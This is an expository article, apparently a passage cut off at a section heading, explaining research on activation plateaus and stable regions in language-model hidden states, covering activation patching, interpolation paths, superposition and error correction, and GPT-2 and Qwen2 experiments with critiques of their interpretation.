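# Stable and unstable regions in the activation space of language models

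## Hidden states and three meanings of stability

A large language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, it has one vector, a long list of numbers, for every piece of the text. Researchers call this vector an activation or a hidden state. They can change one of these vectors slightly at a chosen layer and run the remaining layers on the altered version. The output may change in proportion to the alteration, hardly change at all, or stay the same until the alteration reaches a certain size and then change suddenly.

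The answer matters for steering, which means editing a model by adding vectors to its activations, because it determines whether doubling the vector doubles the effect. Several experiments since 2024, the earliest on GPT-2, suggest that the model's output changes little near the original activation and then changes sharply at a boundary farther out. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and much of it has appeared only in preprints, workshop papers and research posts. It is unknown how far the findings apply to the largest systems.

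### From tokens to logits

Nearly all the models under study are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A learned table, the embedding matrix, holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. At each position in the text, the model starts from the vector for the token there. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies open models including Qwen2-0.5B, where $d$ is 896, and OLMo-7B, where $d$ is 4,096.

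From then on every layer adds something to this running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a residual stream: at any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and editing models from the inside, give the update in two lines, here with $h$ for the stream:

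$$h^{\text{mid}} = h^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{l}), \qquad h^{l+1} = h^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(h^{\text{mid}})$$

Token positions exchange information only through attention. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ entries. Many experiments perturb only the last token, which confines the effect to that position because no position receives information from later ones. A change at an earlier token can spread through attention to every token after it.

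Because each block adds its output to the stream, any deviation already there is carried forward unchanged. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A deviation therefore fades only if a later block adds a vector that partly cancels it, or if the rest of the stream grows so large that the deviation is small by comparison.

Both equations leave out normalization, which turns out to matter a good deal for perturbations. Modern transformers rescale the stream before each block takes its input. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the common version, LayerNorm, as

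$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, the symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Geometrically, subtracting the mean projects the vector onto a hyperplane, and dividing by $\sigma$ puts it on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, skips the centring. In both versions the length of the stream drops out, so a vector and its double give the next block the same input.

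After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state $h^{L}$ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, $s = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{L})$. The softmax function, $p(v) = e^{s_v} / \sum_w e^{s_w}$, converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Replacing an activation mid-pass

Perturbation experiments take their method from activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites part of a model's internal state during a run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at one chosen place with its saved counterpart. The rest of the run proceeds as usual, and the change in the logits for "Paris"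 and "Rome" indicates how much the replaced vector had to do with the landmark. The researcher can replace the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or something smaller, such as the output of a single attention head.

In a stability experiment, the researcher can construct the inserted vector instead of taking it from a prompt. Janiak and colleagues run prompt $p$, replace the stream after the first layer at the last position with $X$, and let the remaining layers run. They write $F_p(X)$ for the resulting last-layer vector at that position. For a fixed prompt, $F_p$ is a function from $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers, so researchers can test it point by point. The function depends on the prompt because attention draws on the earlier tokens. A response curve plots the change in a later layer or in the output against the size of the perturbation. A flat part of the curve around the original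 activation is called an activation plateau.

### Insensitive outputs, contracting layers, persistent geometry

"Stable" can mean at least three things when people say it of activations, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One meaning of stability is that a small change to an activation barely changes the model's predictions. Janiak and colleagues use the term "stable region" in this sense, for a set of activations that lead to nearly the same output. At the region's boundaries, a small change to an activation changes the output greatly.

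Contraction is a property of the layers, meaning that two nearby activations come out closer together than they went in. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative version, in which a region counts as an attracting basin if the layers pack activations more densely there than in the surrounding space. This is a weaker condition than being an attractor in dynamical systems theory, because if the layers stretch the whole space, a basin may only be the place where they stretch it least.

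Persistence of geometry concerns the arrangement of many activations at once. Suppose we record which of a hundred sentences have activations close to each other. If the same pattern appears at the next layer, later in training, or in a different model, the arrangement has persisted. Testing this doesn't require perturbing the activations. Research on manifolds, the curved surfaces on which activations may lie, is often about stability in this sense. The comparison has to ignore rotations. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates of two models need not match.

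What follows is mainly about insensitivity and contraction. None of the three properties implies another, and two toy networks show this for insensitivity and contraction. Suppose a state has two coordinates $(u, v)$, every layer doubles $v$ and leaves $u$ alone, and the unembedding uses only $u$. A nudge of 0.01 in $v$ grows to 10.24 after ten layers but doesn't change the output, which is insensitivity without contraction. Now suppose instead that the layers together shrink every difference tenfold and the unembedding multiplies by a thousand. This is contraction without insensitivity, because the activations converge but the logits move a hundred times as far as the nudge.

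A network whose layers only rotate the space preserves every distance, so its geometry persists perfectly. But nothing contracts, and the output stays sensitive as long as the unembedding uses every direction. Conversely, two separately trained models could both have flat regions and contracting layers but arrange those regions quite differently relative to one another. A real model may well have all three properties, but each must be measured separately.

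### Distances between outputs

Three measures recur, and Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, the first report on plateaus, already used all of them. For two activations $h$ and $h'$ the L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

$$\|h-h'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-h'_i)^2}, \qquad 1 - \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|_2\,\|h'\|_2}$$

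The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares next-token distributions. With $p$ for the original run and $q$ for the perturbed one,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If $p$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $q$ gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping $p$ and $q$ makes it about 0.51.

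These measures can give different results. Doubling the last-layer vector moves it an L2 distance equal to its original length, but the cosine distance and the KL divergence are both zero. The KL divergence is zero because the final normalization discards length.

L2 distance, KL divergence and cosine distance also differ in shape near zero, which matters more for plateaus. Suppose the last-layer vector shifts in exact proportion to the perturbation. L2 distance then grows linearly, while KL divergence and cosine distance start out quadratically, so half the shift gives about a quarter of the value. Their curves look flat at the start even though the network has not suppressed the perturbation. A flat start in a KL plot is weak evidence for a plateau unless there is a baseline to compare it with. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and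 colleagues (2024) relied mainly on L2 distance, explaining that KL plots tend to obscure the structure of plateaus.

Raw L2 distances vary in scale from prompt to prompt, so researchers often rescale them. Janiak and colleagues divide by the distance at the end of the path. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) uses $\|x-A\| / (\|x-A\|+\|x-B\|)$, where $x$ is the output at some step and $A$ and $B$ are the outputs at the two ends. This ratio runs from 0 to 1, but two outputs that are far apart can share the same value.

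### Straight and curved paths

A perturbation also needs a path. Linear interpolation between activations $A$ and $B$ follows the straight line $A + t(B-A)$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. Spherical interpolation turns the vector at a constant rate instead. With $\Omega$ for the angle between $A$ and $B$, and $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ for the two vectors scaled to length one, the direction at step $t$ is

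$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)\,\hat A + \sin(t\Omega)\,\hat B}{\sin\Omega}$$

Shinkle and Heimersheim then set the length by interpolating between $\|A\|$ and $\|B\|$, so that the vectors never become unusually short.

Linear interpolation between two activations shortens the vectors along the path. Janiak and colleagues, who use this method, expect most such paths to stay close to the sphere on which activations roughly lie, because the space has so many dimensions. How close they stay depends on the angle between the two activations. If the two have equal length, the midpoint is about 3% shorter than the ends when they are 30 degrees apart, and 29% shorter when they are perpendicular. In the perpendicular case, the direction also changes twice as fast in the middle of the path as at the ends. Later blocks can also change the direction more there, because adding a fixed vector turns a short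 vector more than a long one. The path itself can therefore cause some of the steepness in the middle of a linear response curve.

Where there is no second activation to aim for, researchers often use a norm-matched perturbation, which rotates the activation $a$ by an angle $\theta$ and keeps its length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write it in essentially this form:

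$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\,\|a\|\,u$$

Here $u$ is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to $a$, scaled to length one. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the activation by about half its length. Most steering adds a vector, which changes angle and length together. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) argue for specifying the two separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*.

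Finlayson and colleagues, who send whole circles of activations through the layers, had another reason to hold length constant. In models that normalize, an activation's direction hardly changes far out along a straight line, so the vector a block adds to its input approaches a constant. The far end of the line therefore carries little information.

### Why a local slope can miss a boundary

The alternative to walking along a path is calculus. For a block $f$ the Jacobian $J(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives $\partial f_i/\partial h_j$, and for a very small change $\delta$

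$$f(h+\delta) \approx f(h) + J(h)\,\delta$$

The Frobenius norm summarizes the matrix $J(h)$ in one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which reflects average sensitivity over all directions. The derivative along one unit direction $u$ is $J(h)u$, and its length can be very different from the Frobenius norm. For example, a block that multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1 has a Frobenius norm of about 10, yet a small change along the second coordinate shrinks tenfold. Shinkle and Heimersheim, who computed the full norm, suggest that the directional derivative might better describe sensitivity along the directions in which activations actually vary. Finlayson and colleagues locate basins by taking the derivative of the output with respect to the angle along their circular paths and comparing its length at different angles.

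The Jacobian of a residual layer is the identity matrix plus the derivative of what the blocks add. The layer therefore contracts a nudge along $u$ only if the blocks' response points partly against the nudge. If the blocks don't respond, the nudge keeps its original size.

All of this describes infinitesimal changes, but real perturbations are finite. Suppose the response to a perturbation of size $x$ is $\tanh(10(x-0.5))$, a smooth step with its boundary at $x = 0.5$.

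| $x$ | response | slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9999 | 0.0018 |
| 0.3 | −0.964 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | −0.762 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.762 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0018 |

The slope at $x = 0$ is about 0.002, so linear extrapolation from that point predicts that a step to $x = 1$ will change the response by about 0.002. The true change is 2.0, roughly a thousand times as much. At $x = 0.5$ the slope is 10, and extrapolation overestimates the change instead. It predicts a rise of 5 between $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, but the response rises by only 1.

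*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) analyses the same gap in language models. For a score $M$ computed from the output, the true effect of a patch is $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$, the slope-based estimate is $\nabla M\cdot\delta$, and the leading part of the error is $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Adding this correction helps when the patch is small enough. In the tanh example, it raises the estimate from 0.002 to 0.02, which is still a hundred times too low, because the boundary barely affects the curvature at $x = 0$, like the slope there.

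*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for assigning credit to inputs, calls the general problem saturation and recommends averaging slopes over the whole path. The recommendation is for explaining predictions, but the arithmetic is the same for a perturbation. In the tanh example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1 gives an estimated change of 1.996. Derivatives can therefore find a boundary if they are computed along the whole path.

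### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much of the research starts from the idea that a model uses certain directions, called feature directions, for one concept each, such as gender or the language of the text. On this view, an activation is roughly a sum of the feature directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A common way to estimate a feature direction is to take two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a contrastive direction. Treating it as a feature direction assumes that the model itself uses it for the concept.

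A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents them along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have many such directions. For example, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Because the directions overlap slightly, each active feature adds a little noise, called interference, along the directions of others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite theoretical work in which a network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress this noise while keeping the real signals. This error correction is one reason to expect plateaus.

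A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to recover the features from recorded activations. It expands an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, typically 16 to 128 times as long as $h$ according to Zhang and colleagues, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by those strengths. Training minimizes $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, the sum of the absolute strengths, pushes most of them to zero. This objective doesn't account for how later layers use the activation, so an SAE can rebuild activations accurately and still contain directions that barely affect the model's output, or miss some that affect it strongly.

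## Flat responses around real activations in GPT-2

In July 2024 Stefan Heimersheim, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, posted the first report on activation plateaus to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The report was interim and unreviewed, and he asked readers to point out mistakes and trivial explanations. He and Jake Mendel, who advised him, wanted to test the theory that a network computing in superposition needs error correction. Error correction that removes interference between features should also dampen small perturbations.

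### Interference and how to remove it

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write an activation as a sum of feature directions $\vec\phi_k$:

$$\vec a(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)\,\vec\phi_k$$

Each feature $f_k(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ has the property in question and 0 if it doesn't. Only a few features are active on any one input. To find out whether feature $k$ is present, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with a read-off vector $\vec r_k$. A feature counts as linearly represented with interference $\varepsilon$ if, for every input,

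$$|\vec r_k \cdot \vec a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$$

This is a stronger condition than having a hyperplane that separates the positive cases from the negative ones. Cases can lie arbitrarily close to such a hyperplane, and Hänni and colleagues show that a single MLP layer then can't always compute whether two features are both present. When $\varepsilon$ is small, every reading is near 0 or near 1, with a gap in between.

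An idealized case shows roughly how large the interference could be, though its numbers are not measurements of GPT-2. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, positive or negative. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1, and a later layer reads off a feature that is absent, so the reading should be 0. Each active feature contributes about 0.036 to the reading, with a random sign. Because these contributions partly cancel, the total grows only with the square root of the number of features, and the reading is typically off by $\sqrt{100}\times 0.036 \approx 0.36$. A threshold at 0.5 would set a reading of that size back to 0. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule in general form, with interference of order $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions.

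A threshold removes the typical error, but some errors are larger. If 100 features are active and the noise is roughly normal, about 8% of absent features read above 0.5, which gives some 1,650 false positives in a dictionary of 20,000. With 10 active features the noise is only 0.11, and about one activation in eight has a false positive. Li and colleagues work out how many dimensions a single layer of thresholds needs to compute the AND of every pair of random features without error. For 100 active features out of 20,000, their formulas give roughly 18,000 to 23,000 dimensions, depending on the thresholds and how one counts errors. The formulas are asymptotic, so these figures are rough, but GPT-2's 768 dimensions are far fewer. Either GPT-2 has fewer features active at once, or training has arranged their directions better than chance, or one round of thresholds leaves a lot of noise.

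A network with only one layer could tolerate some noise. Hänni and colleagues start with this case, a single layer that must compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Their design instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To read off one pair, the next layer averages over the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Unrelated features also activate a few of those neurons, but the averaging makes their contribution small. This design needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs, but it adds a little new interference to every output. If such layers are stacked directly, the error can grow exponentially with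 depth.

Their remedy is to put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. Provided the incoming interference is small enough, this layer returns the same features with the interference cut by a large factor. Each of its units adds up signed readings from a random subset of features and then rounds the sum to a whole number. For values between 0 and 1 the rounding function is

$$\mathrm{round}(x) = 3\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)]$$

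and further copies of the same step handle the other integers from −2 to 2. An input of 0.2 comes out as 0 and an input of 0.9 as 1, so an error of less than a third disappears altogether. Between one third and two thirds the slope is 3, and differences grow: 0.5 stays at 0.5, while 0.6 becomes 0.8. Plotted against its input, the output is flat, then steep, then flat again, which is the shape of an activation plateau with a boundary at its edge.

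The construction proves that such layers can exist, but not that training produces them. The networks in the proofs are plain stacks of MLP layers without attention or a residual stream, the features are binary, and the guarantees hold only as the networks become very large. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at neural computation could turn out to be confused. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds on the size of network that such computation requires. That work was also mathematical, whereas Heimersheim examined a trained model.

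### Real and random starting points

He fed GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 10-token sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. At the last token position, he changed the residual stream as it entered the second layer. He measured the effect either as the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions or as the L2 distance between the corresponding vectors after the last layer. He either added a vector in a fixed direction, increasing its length up to that of the activation, or rotated the activation at constant length until it pointed in the opposite direction.

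The main comparison applied perturbations in random directions to two kinds of starting point, real activations from web text and random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached 40 degrees when starting from a real activation, but rose immediately when starting from a random vector. The same contrast appeared with straight-line perturbations and in the distances between late-layer activations. Heimersheim also mapped the KL divergence over the plane through three real activations and found a flat area around each.

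Forty degrees is a large rotation. A vector turned that far keeps 77% of its length along the old direction and has 64% along a new, perpendicular one. The straight-line distance between the old and new vectors is about two thirds of their length. Most of the interference in the theory is much smaller than this, so if error correction causes the plateau, it tolerates much larger perturbations in random directions than it usually needs to.

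The random starting points serve as a baseline for the flat start in the KL plot, since the same measure and the same kind of direction gave no flat start there. Still, the plateau isn't perfectly level. In a post on follow-up experiments with GPT-2 small, Daniel Lee reports that the L2 distance at layer 11 grows in proportion to the size of small perturbations. He perturbed the stream at layer 6, at every token position, and averaged over about 2 million tokens, so his curves aren't directly comparable with Heimersheim's. But they suggest that GPT-2 doesn't completely remove small deviations, as an ideal rounding layer would.

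The 40-degree figure is Heimersheim's description of plotted curves from one small model. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, which came out two months later, also found plateaus around activations from real text.

### Why the random vectors have to match

Heimersheim matched the mean and covariance because isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere in the space, gave very different results. GPT-2 was much less sensitive to perturbations in these directions than to perturbations towards covariance-matched random vectors, so he dropped isotropic directions as a baseline.

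Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, a pattern recorded in their covariance matrix. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 768 dimensions carry 90% of the variance. An isotropic direction has only 50/768, or about 6.5%, of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, while a covariance-matched direction has about 90%. At equal length, the covariance-matched direction therefore moves the activation nearly four times as far within those dimensions, which are plausibly the ones that later layers use. Anyone who compares feature directions with isotropic noise will find that the feature directions have larger effects, even if the model treats them no differently from any other direction of high variance.

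GPT-2 responded quite differently when the starting point was a random vector instead of a real activation, even though the random vectors had the same mean and covariance as real activations. They therefore matched real activations in their average, their spread in every direction and the correlations between directions, though Heimersheim didn't match the length of individual vectors. The plateau must depend on some finer property of real activations that a normal distribution doesn't reproduce.

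Sparse features that are either on or off would be such a property, as an example without superposition shows. Suppose a network has 768 features on 768 perpendicular axes, with 100 on at any time, and the next layer applies the rounding function from the previous section to each feature. In a real activation, every reading is exactly 0 or 1, in the middle of a flat step, so small perturbations have no effect. In a normally distributed vector with the same mean and covariance, the readings can take any value, with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.34. About 22% of them, or some 167 features, fall between one third and two thirds, where the slope is 3, so even very small perturbations change the output. Such a network would reproduce Heimersheim's contrast even though it has no interference to correct.

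### Towards another real activation

The theory also suggested that a perturbation along a single feature direction would cross the threshold early, because it would be concentrated on one feature. A random perturbation is spread thinly over all the features, of which Heimersheim assumed there are perhaps 20,000, and stays below the threshold on each. He had no list of GPT-2's true features, so he instead used differences between pairs of real activations, which he called "poor man's feature directions". He assumed that a real activation has on the order of 100 active features, so such a difference should involve a couple of hundred, far fewer than a random direction does.

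The 768-dimensional illustration shows how this would work. An activation with 100 features at strength 1 is about 10 units long. Rotating it by an angle $\theta$ towards a second activation with 100 different features lowers the reading for each old feature to $\cos\theta$ and raises the reading for each new one to $\sin\theta$, if we ignore the interference that was already there. With a threshold of 0.5, the new features switch on at 30 degrees. If the rotation is in a random direction instead, a typical absent feature gains at most 0.36, which is too little to switch it on, so nothing happens until the old features fall below 0.5 at 60 degrees. The exact angles depend on the assumed threshold, but for any threshold between about 0.4 and 0.7 the plateau ends sooner in the direction of the other activation. Heimersheim's own explanation covers only absent features switching on, not active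 ones weakening.

His measurements agreed with the prediction. The KL divergence jumped at a smaller angle and distance when he moved the activation toward another real activation than when he moved it toward a covariance-matched random vector, and the curves for other prompts looked similar. As a simple test, he recorded the angle at which the divergence passed 0.5. This angle separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though he found the histograms less convincing than the curves.

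Heimersheim then asked whether real directions are local optima of sensitivity, so that tilting one slightly would lengthen the plateau. In a map of directions between one real activation and two random ones, the real activation was at a peak of sensitivity. If that held in general, a search for the most sensitive directions might recover a model's features without any training data. But a map with two random corners covers only two of the hundreds of ways to tilt a vector in 768 dimensions. He also expected many tilts to increase sensitivity, because a direction made up of 100 features should have a stronger effect when it shifts towards any one of them.

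In September 2024 he added a note to the report saying that he had become less confident in the results on sensitive directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) had found that the gap between real and random directions almost vanishes when neither kind is computed by subtracting the original activation. Lee reproduced the original curves, but their implications for features are now doubtful. The same is true of the local optimum, because it depends on the same kind of direction. The result about starting points doesn't depend on that comparison, since it used only random directions.

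### Chan's objection

Lawrence Chan, a coauthor of the theory that Heimersheim set out to test, welcomed the experiments in a comment under the report but doubted that they were relevant to the theory. He argued that two ordinary assumptions lead to the same results, with or without superposition. The first is that the model behaves correctly on real text, and that correct behaviour rarely depends on small variations in the input. The second is that the model stores information along particular directions and reads it linearly.

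Chan's example for the first assumption is a question from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Researchers usually put five worked examples before the question. A different five would change the activations slightly, but a model that can answer the question has to give much the same output. There should therefore be a plateau around any activation from real text. Far from real text, the output may not be stable, because training never required it to be. The second assumption explains sensitive directions. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every read-off direction, so a perturbation along it hardly changes any reading, but a perturbation along a read-off direction changes that reading a lot. Chan concluded that the results were mainly a sanity check of the method, and suggested applying it to sparse autoencoders.

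Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't distinguish superposition from its absence. He had assumed superposition and was interested in error correction. But he didn't accept correct behaviour as an explanation, because it requires the model to be insensitive but doesn't explain how the model achieves this.

In his reply, he considered three possible mechanisms. The first was that the probabilities do change, but the favourite token is so far ahead that it remains the most likely. He thought this unlikely because the change would show up in the KL divergence. The second was that the perturbation reaches the last layer at full strength, and the final normalization, the unembedding or the softmax hides it. To check this, he had perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second. With so little of the network left to run, the difference between real and random directions disappeared, which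 would be odd if the conversion into probabilities were producing that difference. The third, which he considered the most likely, was that the layers in between weaken a perturbation when the activation comes from real text. He suggested that thresholds in ReLU-like functions could be one cause. He still thought some kind of error correction was needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

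Chan is right about superposition. The network with 768 perpendicular features has no superposition, yet it shows the same contrast between real and random starting points. Hänni and colleagues are also careful on this point, calling the plateaus in GPT-2 "weak evidence" for an error-correcting mechanism.

Chan's two assumptions don't fully account for the measurements. Behaving correctly on real text constrains a model's response only to activations that real text produces. A random rotation of 40 degrees probably gives a vector that no text produces, and a model could respond wildly there without making a mistake on its training data. Linear read-off explains why a nudge in a random direction does little, but it predicts the same for a random starting point, where GPT-2 responded at once. If the layers were linear, a given nudge would shift the last layer by the same amount from any starting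 point. So the difference between real and random starting points requires a nonlinearity, and real activations have to lie where it keeps the response small, which Chan's assumptions allow but don't predict.

Heimersheim's test at the twelfth layer compared two kinds of direction, so it bears only on the result he came to doubt two months later. The L2 distances after the last layer are better evidence for the plateau. They show the same contrast between starting points before the model has computed any probabilities, so the conversion to probabilities can't be causing it. Somewhere between the second layer and the last, GPT-2 responds differently to deviations from real activations than to deviations from random vectors.

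Calling this error correction doesn't explain it, because the term covers any process by which later layers reduce the effect of small deviations. *Activation plateaus*, from 2025, examines which parts of the network are responsible. The superposition theory claims more specifically that the correction suppresses noise but not genuine features. Random directions alone can't test that claim. The test requires comparing directions that are good candidates for real features with mixtures of them, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did in 2026.

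## Interpolating between prompts: stable regions and their boundaries

Heimersheim's perturbations started at one real activation and moved away from it. In September 2024, Janiak and colleagues, including Heimersheim, instead followed the whole line from one prompt's activation to another's, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They presented the results at a NeurIPS workshop. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), apparently the same work under another title, describes its experiments as preliminary.

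### From one prompt to the other

The procedure needs two prompts, $p_A$ and $p_B$. The researchers run the model on each and save the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token, after the first layer. They then patch points on the straight line between $A$ and $B$ into the run on $p_A$, at 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each step they measure how far the vector after the last layer has moved from its value in the clean run:

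$$d(\alpha) = \|F_{p_A}(A) - F_{p_A}(A + \alpha(B-A))\|_2$$

They plot $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

The earlier tokens come from $p_A$ for every value of $\alpha$. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, all earlier positions hold the same vectors in both runs, so at $\alpha=1$ the model computes exactly what it would compute on $p_B$. If the prompts are unrelated, at $\alpha=1$ the model processes the last token of $p_B$ with the earlier tokens of $p_A$ as context.

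Janiak and colleagues began by writing six pairs of prompts that differ only at the end. They labelled three pairs dissimilar (D) and three similar (S).

| Pair | Shared beginning | End of $p_A$ | End of $p_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The house at the end of the street was | very | in |
| D2 | He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was | had |
| D3 | And then she picked up the phone to call | her | him |
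| S1 | She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist | dust |
| S2 | In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of | in |
| S3 | The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking | spectacular |

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for the dissimilar pairs were flat, then jumped, then flattened again, while the curves for the similar pairs were close to straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the activations of dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, with one boundary between them, and that those of similar prompts probably lie in the same region.

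The flat part at the start of a curve is better evidence of a stable region than the flat part at the end. Near the start, $d(\alpha)$ is close to zero, so the output has hardly changed. Near the end, $d(\alpha)$ is close to $d(1)$, which only means that the output stays at about the same distance from where it began. The output could still be changing while that distance stays the same. For the three dissimilar pairs, a second measurement makes this unlikely. The model's most likely next word is "quiet" after "was very" and "a" after "was in". The difference between the logits of these two words, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changed along the path in much the same way as the distance did.

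### Does a straight curve mean a shared region?

Dividing by $d(1)$ makes pairs comparable but removes the size of the change. Suppose that unrelated prompts typically produce outputs 100 units apart, and that replacing "mist" with "dust" moves the output by 2 units. A straight curve would then mean that the output hardly changes anywhere on the path, as expected inside a stable region. But if the output moved 100 units at a steady rate, the curve would look the same, and there would be no stable region.

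Janiak and colleagues read straight curves in both ways. For similar prompts in a trained model, they take a straight curve as a sign that the activations share a region. For randomly initialized models, which also gave nearly straight curves, they conclude that there are no stable regions. Either reading may be correct, but we can't tell which from the curve alone. To tell, we would need to compare the actual value of $d(1)$ with the usual distance between outputs.

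The labels are also open to question. "Her" and "him" are close in meaning, but the pair is labelled dissimilar, perhaps because the most likely continuation changes from "mom" to a full stop. "Pages of" and "pages in" also need different continuations, but that pair is labelled similar.

In a larger analysis in the same paper, Janiak and colleagues used no hand-written labels and sorted pairs of prompts by the steepest slope of their relative curves in Qwen2-0.5B. Each curve rises from 0 to 1 over a path of length 1, so a straight line would have a slope of 1 throughout. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs whose steepest slope was above 10 ended in different tokens. The researchers present this as quantitative evidence that the regions follow meaning.

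Their examples point to a simpler explanation, that the regions follow the identity of the last token. One of the low-slope pairs ends in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", and another ends in "his full name." and "to start." The prompts in each pair share their last token but not their meaning. After a single layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mainly on which token is there, so $A$ and $B$ are likely to be close together before the interpolation starts. The result therefore fits this explanation as well as it fits regions that follow meaning. To separate the two, one could compare prompts that end in different tokens but mean the same thing, at a later layer, where the context has had more influence. Janiak and colleagues did try patching after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B. The curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle, which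 shows that the jumps aren't peculiar to the first layer but doesn't test what the regions mean.

The steep slopes are harder to explain away, because the faster turning in the middle of a straight path can produce only a little of this steepness. If $A$ and $B$ are equally long and perpendicular, and the network only normalizes, the steepest slope of the relative curve is about 1.3. Even with 120 degrees between $A$ and $B$, it stays below 1.8. A slope of 10 is much too steep to come from this turning alone. A curve that kept that slope for its whole rise would complete the entire change within a tenth of the path.

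### Model size and training

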